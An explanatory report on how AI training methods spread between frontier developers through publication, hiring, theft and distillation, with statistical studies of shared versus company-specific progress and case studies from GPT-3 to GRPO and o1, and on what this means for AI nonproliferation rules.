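# How AI training methods spread between developers through publication, job moves and espionage, and whether arms-control-style limits on AI must restrict ideas

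## What an algorithmic insight is and how it can spread

The behaviour of modern AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, depends on a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that a computer adjusts during training. A small group of companies, known as frontier developers, trains the most capable models. They keep much of their work secret but still learn a great deal from one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff, studying each other's products and, by some accounts, stealing. They mainly acquire know-how in these ways. Governments have an interest in this know-how because many proposals for keeping dangerous AI from spreading begin with chips and model files rather than know-how.

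### Inputs, stages and effective compute

Training a model takes compute, data, methods and people. Compute is the computing work, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Data means the text, images and other examples from which the model learns. Methods turn compute and data into a capable system, and people find those methods and make them work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, a developer starting from scratch now spends hundreds of millions of dollars on these inputs for a leading system.

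*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, sorts methods by the stage at which they help. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind improved this stage in 2022 by finding that a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one trained with the same compute. Post-training then refines the model. This stage includes reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which the model writes out attempts at mathematics or programming problems and is rewarded when a checkable answer is right. Other methods help only when the finished model runs. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large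 model checks them, which shortens the wait for an answer.

The training stage that matters most can change within a year or two. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the same data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra,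 Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A list of sensitive methods drawn up in 2023 and focused on pretraining would have missed the methods behind most of OpenAI's gains over the next two years.

With better methods, developers can reach the same performance using less compute. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the compute a developer used multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. If a given level of performance took 100 units of compute in the reference year and takes 25 today, the multiplier is four, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 4 × 10^25. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from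 2012 to 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The compute used in frontier training runs also grew about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew roughly fifteenfold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability for a given amount of compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured gains depend strongly on the scale of training and on the model chosen as the reference point, so a single multiplier leaves out a lot. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from companies training larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect of scale with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model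 process each word, might multiply efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by four in a run of 10^25 FLOP. It would then be much more useful to a frontier developer than to a university group.

### What counts as an insight, and what makes one leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" AI systems, for instance by making them more capable or cheaper to train and run. The definition covers both an idea and its working implementation, but excludes chips, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes textbook knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a model's weights), unless a company has built it into something proprietary.

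The line is least clear around data. A method for cleaning text counts as an insight and the cleaned text does not, but anyone who obtains the text gets much of the benefit without seeing the method. This matters because much of the measured progress in training comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better model methods for a 3.7-fold gain. They used at most 10^19 FLOP, far below frontier scale, and only public material, so the ratio inside a leading company could be quite different.

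RAND lists six properties that determine how exposed an insight is and how much a rival would gain from it. The first is size. Some insights are a tuning trick or a new way of phrasing a prompt, which someone can explain in a sentence or two. Others are an entire training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. An employee can memorize a trick and get it past any search of bags and laptops, but taking the pipeline means copying many files, which a security team could detect.

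The number of people who need the insight matters almost as much. A small research team can keep some methods to itself, but many are useless until engineers and IT staff across the company apply them, and each additional person could leak them. An insight may be recorded in source code, a design document or slides for executives, or exist only in someone's head, and it often exists in several of these forms at once. Locking down the code repository therefore doesn't prevent an engineer from describing the method in conversation.

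Insights also vary widely in how easily outsiders can detect them. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, while anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem before answering. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its test results, answers and response times.

An insight's value to someone else depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. A method transfers well if it works across different models, chips and tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions innovations that do not transfer well because they suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). A method's shelf life ends when a better one appears or somebody else finds the same one, which may take weeks or years.

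Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Their main example is the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, whose central mechanism lets a model weigh which words in a passage bear on one another. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea so compact could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Google's researchers published the transformer themselves in 2017, so that judgement is untested and nobody knows how long the idea would have stayed secret.

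### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A thief who copies the weights of a frontier model and has enough chips to run it can use the model at once, though newer models will overtake it. The thief can also train it further for other purposes, all without doing any research. A stolen method does not provide a working model, but the recipient can use it to improve one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. An adversary who had learned the technique before its publication could have used it to make every later language model of its own much more useful.

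All this holds only if the recipient can act on the method, which takes chips, data and capable engineers. A group without them could still sell the method to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one weakness. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had both good methods and substantial resources. Its V3 and R1 models came close to leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the compute and budget, which the RAND team attributes in part to algorithmic innovation. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for V3's final training run, which excluded earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

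Weights and methods also need different protection. A company can keep a weight file on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops. Methods are found on laptops, in chat messages and in people's memories, so RAND wrote a separate set of security levels for them. Someone who has the weights can still work out some of the methods used to produce them.

### The channels

A method can reach another developer in at least eight ways:

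- Papers: researchers publish a method in enough detail for others to rebuild it.
- Conferences: a talk, or a question afterwards, can bring out details that the written version omits.
- Product behaviour: rivals use a released product and infer from its answers and speed how it works.
- Released weights: anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and examine its structure, whether or not the developer has described the training.
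- Hiring: researchers take their skills to the next employer, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that nondisclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop general know-how from moving with them.
- Informal talk: AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spoke of insiders who leak milestones and of a culture of boasting about capabilities.
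- Theft: an intruder breaks into a company's network, or an employee copies code and documents for someone outside.
- Independent rediscovery: two groups that start from the same published work arrive at the same method, however well each keeps its secrets.

Through several of these channels, a rival can learn that something works without learning the method behind it. This knowledge is valuable because it helps the rival decide which line of research to fund. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", though the figures don't show how to achieve them. When Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published its own curve in reply, Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies seldom release such numbers.

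Distillation, which fits awkwardly into the list, means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can distill someone else's model by collecting its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Far less data can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system.

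Through distillation, a student model acquires its teacher's behaviour. The student may solve the same problems, but its developer may still not know how the teacher's developer chose the data, designed the rewards or kept the training stable. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread capabilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. It only partly spreads ideas, and is otherwise closer to copying a product. The technique is itself an algorithmic insight, though it has long been public, and an observant rival may learn something about how a teacher was trained from the reasoning it writes out.

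### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people and teams have but that written instructions do not fully convey. A paper on a training method normally describes the version that worked. The team that wrote it also knows which versions failed, which settings to change when the model grows, and which warning signs to take seriously. Another team can recover much of this knowledge by repeating the experiments, which takes time and compute, or it can hire someone from the original team.

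How training methods spread depends heavily on how much of the valuable know-how is tacit. If the best insights are mostly short and easy to explain, like the transformer, secrecy will often fail, and a follower only needs to hear of them. If they are mostly large pieces of engineering that need an experienced team to keep them running, a leaked document gives away less, and job moves matter more than papers. The statistical evidence in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) points to both shared progress and gains specific to individual companies.

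### The policy question

A nonproliferation regime is a set of rules, usually international, meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. For AI, chips and weights are the obvious things to regulate, because inspectors can count chips, governments can restrict their export, and owners can guard weight files. Current proposals rely on hardware controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

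Better training methods make rules that target only the largest computing clusters less effective over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example: if efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who began with the largest clusters would have to monitor ever smaller ones, or else include smaller clusters from the start.

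How fast the compute threshold falls for other developers depends on how methods spread. An insight that stays inside one company lowers the compute that company needs but doesn't change the threshold for outsiders. Once the insight spreads, the threshold falls for all of them, including groups too small for any inspector to have noticed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* models improvements as benefiting every developer and acknowledges that this is a simplification. Successful secrecy could considerably slow how fast developers with small budgets catch up, but in the model they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remains shared.

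Limits on the models themselves have a similar problem. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and stay within them until they can monitor AI better. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that a limit on pretraining would tempt companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the wait to look for better ways to train.

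A regime that doesn't restrict ideas must therefore monitor more and more hardware, and the relevant clusters may eventually become too small to find. The alternative is to slow the spread of ideas by limiting what researchers publish, discuss and take to new jobs. Those limits would restrict useful work as well as dangerous work. Amodei, for example, counts on rival companies adopting safety techniques after they are published.

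## Statistical studies of shared and private progress

Nobody records how methods move between companies, so researchers infer it from finished models. They note each model's developer, release date, training compute and test score. If models from many developers reach the same score with less compute each year, useful methods have probably become common across the field. If one developer's models keep outscoring others of similar date and compute, that developer probably knows or does something the others don't.

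The best-known early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated one rate of progress for the whole field, the eight-month halving that the RAND team cites, so the estimate does not compare companies or show which of them had the methods. Over the whole period, they put the gain in efficiency at about 22,000-fold, while developers increased compute about 10-million-fold.

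### Separating the field from the company

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to separate shared from private progress in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with scores corrected for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

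logit(y) = β₀ + β·log(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The logit, ln(y / (1 − y)), converts it to log-odds, which allows for the fact that scores rise more slowly near the top and bottom of the scale.
- c is training compute, which the researchers calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. β is the rise in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute.
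- δ is the date effect, which stands for shared progress. It has one value for each of three periods, and the earliest (October 2022 to September 2023) serves as the zero point.
- ν is the developer effect, or "secret sauce". Ten well-known developers have a value each, and the rest fall into groups by size. The group of small developers is the zero point.
- ε is whatever remains, meaning how far a model departs from what its compute, date and developer would predict. β₀ is a constant.

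The estimate of β was 0.789, so a model that scored 30% would score about 49% with ten times the compute, given the same date and developer. Dividing any other effect by β and raising ten to the result converts that effect into a multiple of compute. The date effect for the last period was 0.692, so a developer in early 2023 needed about 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to reach the same score.

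The researchers used a Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to see how much each term contributes to the differences between models. The date effects improve the fit by different amounts depending on which other terms are already in the equation, so the technique adds the terms in every possible order and averages each term's improvement to the fit.

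| Source of difference | Share of score differences | Size in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% in the full sample, 45% among major developers | 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Shared progress | 3–10%, depending on the sample | 7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024 |
| Developer | 14–18% in the headline result, up to 34% in narrower samples | Up to 61-fold, against small developers |
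| Individual model | 32–47%, depending on the sample | 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles |

The small share for shared progress is consistent with methods spreading quickly. If every developer adopted a new method on the same day, all scores would rise together and the method would create no differences among models of the same date. The 7.5-fold gain is better evidence of how fast methods spread, and it suggests that developers came to share a good deal of know-how in under two years.

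That estimate is less reliable than it looks. The effects for the second and third periods are almost the same (0.702 and 0.692), so all of the measured gain had occurred by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, neither date effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, although both are when only the 61 largest of those models are counted. Smaller developers may have been catching up with what the major ones already knew, but with so few models the pattern could also be noise.

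The developer effects show that some advantages did not fully spread during the sample's two and a half years. But the 61-fold figure compares the most efficient major developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, with small developers, many of them non-profits. DeepSeek was estimated to be only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, so the gap between named companies is about 27-fold. The central estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly tenfold and ninefold, but they are so uncertain that either company might have no advantage. The firmest evidence of secret sauce therefore comes from companies that stand out in this sample for efficient small models, not from those usually thought to have the most valuable secrets.

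Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's private technology, so some of that technology may not be a method. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of a large teacher model will look very efficient, because the formula counts only the compute for the small one. A rival that learned the method would still need the teacher model.

Model efficiency has a 41-fold spread within companies, even though colleagues presumably have access to much the same secrets. Some of the gap may come from specialisation, and some from experiments that happened to work. A developer that acquires the recipe for one model, for example by hiring an engineer who worked on it, may therefore get something much better or much worse than the other company's average.

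At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The researchers compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or about 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. In their model, scaling alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and company effects 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. On these estimates, a rival with all of OpenAI's methods but a tenth of its chips could not have built GPT-4.5.

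Private methods mattered more for models trained with little compute. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that scored at least 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to this fall, so a developer with a modest budget had a lot to gain both from what the field already shared and from what particular companies kept private. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

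### What the regression cannot show

A date effect looks the same whether a method spread through a paper, a new hire or a stolen file, or several teams discovered it independently. It also includes improvements in public datasets, and would include any rise in scores caused by test questions appearing in later training data. A secret known only to several leading companies would count partly as shared progress.

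The equation also cannot show how long a secret lasts. It gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole sample, so a large advantage that disappeared after six months could look like a smaller one that never faded. If a company found something important halfway through the sample period, part of the gain would appear in the individual model effects.

The sample creates a further complication because most of the models come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and 770 of them are built on only 211 base models. Many entries are therefore adaptations of somebody else's release, and their makers obtained most of the capability by downloading it. The researchers had to use compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for the largest proprietary models. When they repeated the analysis without those models, scaling still accounted for most of the progress at the frontier.

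The estimates also depend on the choice of test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between individual models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. A measure that combines many benchmarks, such as the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, would depend less on any one of them. The sample also ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, because the researchers had no data on the compute those models use while answering. It therefore provides almost no evidence about how reinforcement learning for reasoning spread between developers.

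### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The equation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in an enormous one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson, tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025). They defined the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method needs C / f(C) to match the performance the old one reaches with compute C. When f(C) is constant, a single multiplier describes the method well. When it rises with C, developers who use more compute save a larger proportion of it.

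The researchers trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that many language models used before the transformer, but combining the changes in one model gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A developer that copies a rival's methods one by one should also expect a smaller total gain than the separate results suggest, since several methods may fix the same weakness.

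The researchers judged from other studies that the innovations they had not tested would add less than another tenfold gain in efficiency. This brought the total at small scale to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Most of the gap was explained when the team trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at modest performance to 29-fold at better performance, and to about 77-fold when they projected the trend to 2017 compute levels.

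The other scale-dependent gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Jared Kaplan and others published a rule for this in 2020, and Hoffmann's team at DeepMind corrected it two years later. The two rules give similar efficiency in the range that Kaplan's team tested but diverge above it. The gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction total 3,360-fold when projected to 2023. The transformer contributed 352-fold and the corrected balance 3.7-fold, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

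By these numbers, a method may be worth little to a poorly equipped recipient. Suppose three groups learned about the transformer in 2017. For every 100 hours of computing that an LSTM needed, the group with the smallest budget would need about 13 hours. A group at the 29-fold level would need about three and a half, and one with a leading developer's budget just over one. The idea would be worth almost ten times as much to the best-equipped group as to the worst-equipped. The small group would gain almost nothing from Hoffmann's correction, because the old rule already worked at its scale. Davidson adds that some innovations may even make small models worse, so a cap on compute would also reduce the value of a leaked method.

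A small developer also has trouble finding such methods or checking the ones it hears about. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from an American AI company, describes many changes that improve tiny models but not large ones. Magic's results are also a reason not to dismiss developers with modest budgets, because its private recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around half a million dollars. The company attributes this to tens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. A developer that obtained the recipe would need all of these changes to benefit from it, but would not need a frontier budget.

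Both of the big gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from published work, by Google in 2017 and DeepMind in 2022. If their reconstruction is right, most of the efficiency gained by 2023 was available to anyone who could read the papers and pay for the chips. But they could test only publicly known innovations. Their total is lower than the older estimate by a factor of about 6.5, and secret methods, better data or an error in the older estimate could explain the gap.

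### The dispute over the yearly rate

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) also found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. The other yearly figures below are calculated from the totals and dates in each study.

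| Estimate | What it covers | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44x | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000x | 2.5x, or 2.8x from the eight-month halving |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at small scale, 2012–2023 | Under 100x | Under 1.6x |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | About 44x, if the two gains multiply | 1.9x |
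| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress only, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5x | About 3.4x |
| Epoch AI | Cost of developing a model | Not given | 3x |

The language-model estimates made at small scale are the lowest, as expected if many methods help only in large training runs. Researchers also disagree about what counts as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han attribute most of the gain they estimate to better data, which some would exclude. Newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed, and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut Ho and colleagues' estimate roughly tenfold.

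Even a company with complete records has to choose how to calculate its gain from better methods. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. Alternatively, the company could run the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. These invented numbers illustrate how growth in compute can be mistaken for progress in methods.

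When methods spread, the relevant rate of progress is the one at the recipient's own scale. The threefold figure may be reasonably accurate for a frontier developer but far too high for a university group that reads the same papers.

### Whether the private share has grown

The MIT team found that compute explained most of the progress at the frontier, but evidence from 2026 makes it harder to believe that this is still true. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Mertens and colleagues had used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5, at least forty times as much. If both figures are right, methods and data have improved enormously since early 2025. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 was too high, the regression overstated the contribution of compute.

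McCandlish did not say which models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the largest Claude models may still exceed that threshold. Greater efficiency also need not be unique to Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their training data.

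Magic's results are more direct evidence of a private advantage, because the company ran its own models and leading open-weight ones on the same unseen text. Magic's recipe matched Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, with 31 to 58 times less compute, depending on the kind of text. Magic estimates that the newer Kimi K3 improved on K2 by a factor of 2.5, so published progress had closed only a small part of the gap. The comparison favours code and AI research, which Magic chose to emphasise, over subjects such as local news.

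In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines to the rest, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Outsiders could only guess at the losses before OpenAI released them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

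A sudden private breakthrough would produce a bend like this, but so would other things. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, in larger runs. If so, its researchers may have been finding methods at a steady pace. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how its models split text into fragments.

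Pretraining loss also does not reflect gains from post-training, such as those that set o3 apart from GPT-4o. A company could therefore have a large secret advantage in reinforcement learning that does not appear in the loss curve.

The private share of progress is a difference between companies, so one company's record cannot settle whether it has grown. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve two weeks after OpenAI's, which allows a rough comparison. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the post, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. The rate of decline therefore increased roughly two and a half times, compared with seven times at OpenAI. The two companies tested their models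 on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable and even the comparison of slopes is loose. Still, the difference gives some reason to think that much of OpenAI's acceleration came from its own progress rather than from progress shared between companies.

Capability scores suggest that the same training method may have reached OpenAI and Anthropic at different times. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have arrived later at Anthropic. If so, the method stayed partly private for about a year, even though everyone could see that it worked. Many commentators instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI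 coding agents, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

A proper test would need the loss on the same text, the training compute and the release date for models from several companies. Developers usually keep the compute secret, and Anthropic has also withheld evidence about its research. When METR examined that research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

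## Case studies of single methods, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

Researchers can use papers, release dates and interviews to trace how a method spread from one company to another. Ben Cottier did this for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. His study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, dates from 2022, when leading developers still published most of their training methods.

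### How GPT-3 spread

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven counted as "GPT-3-like", which meant roughly that they learned by predicting text, used every part of the network on every word, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Cottier used public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have contributed so far.

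DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. The first successful explicit copy was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed.

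Compute held followers back most, followed by expertise. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including trial runs, and that the compute for OPT-175B cost about $6 million two years later, with better chips and more public software. Compute and expertise could partly replace each other. A developer with about $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware that only three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion weights would have been enough.

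Few developers lacked ideas, because the papers were public. In every case Cottier studied, the developers had disclosed the architecture, the training process and the hyperparameters (the settings a team chooses before training). Cottier estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saved a replicator only about 8% of the compute. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. But these figures measure how much the details helped teams that already knew the general design, so they understate the value of publication as a whole.

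Google and DeepMind, among the strongest laboratories, already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's judgement, they lacked only the knowledge that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries within about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

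Cottier warned that many of the estimates could be off by a factor of ten and that a few cases from one narrow field might not generalise. Cottier also forecast, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would publish less. The company that first demonstrated reasoning models, for example, kept its method secret.

### The group-relative method, February 2024

Part of the recipe that later spread was already public by then. In February 2024, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

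Reinforcement learning requires an estimate of whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and others at OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in an answer. This value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO replaces its predictions with the average score of several answers that the model being trained gives to the same question.

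The steps for one question are:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. A scoring system gives each answer a reward, r.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The computer adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success on a hard question gets more weight. If all eight were right or all eight wrong,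 the rewards would not differ and the model would learn nothing from the question.

In the update, every token (word or word fragment) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. For each token, the computer calculates a ratio, ρ, which is the token's probability under the model being adjusted divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. It then adjusts the weights to increase the average of this quantity:

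min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice, and a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.30. Raising the probability to 0.36 brings ρ to 1.2, and raising it further does not improve the objective. For a token in a wrong answer with the same starting probability, lowering it below 0.24 does not improve the objective either. These limits keep a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

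Over many questions, useful habits such as checking a result occur more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so the updates gradually make them more common, even though this procedure does not identify which step of a correct solution helped.

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a model with 7 billion weights, using about 144,000 questions and 64 answers per question. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Anyone who read the paper in early 2024 had the full formula and most of the settings, but little reason to expect the method to produce a model that writes pages of reasoning.

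### o1, September 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced a new model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students, in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

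The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the base model. OpenAI also showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. It did publish a few complete examples, in which rivals could see the model trying different approaches and correcting itself. In a talk the following month, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three OpenAI researchers described the same behaviour in general terms.

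Outsiders had to guess at the rest of o1's training method. A week after the launch, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step examples written by people. The observers may have been right, but DeepSeek soon found that such examples were unnecessary.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025

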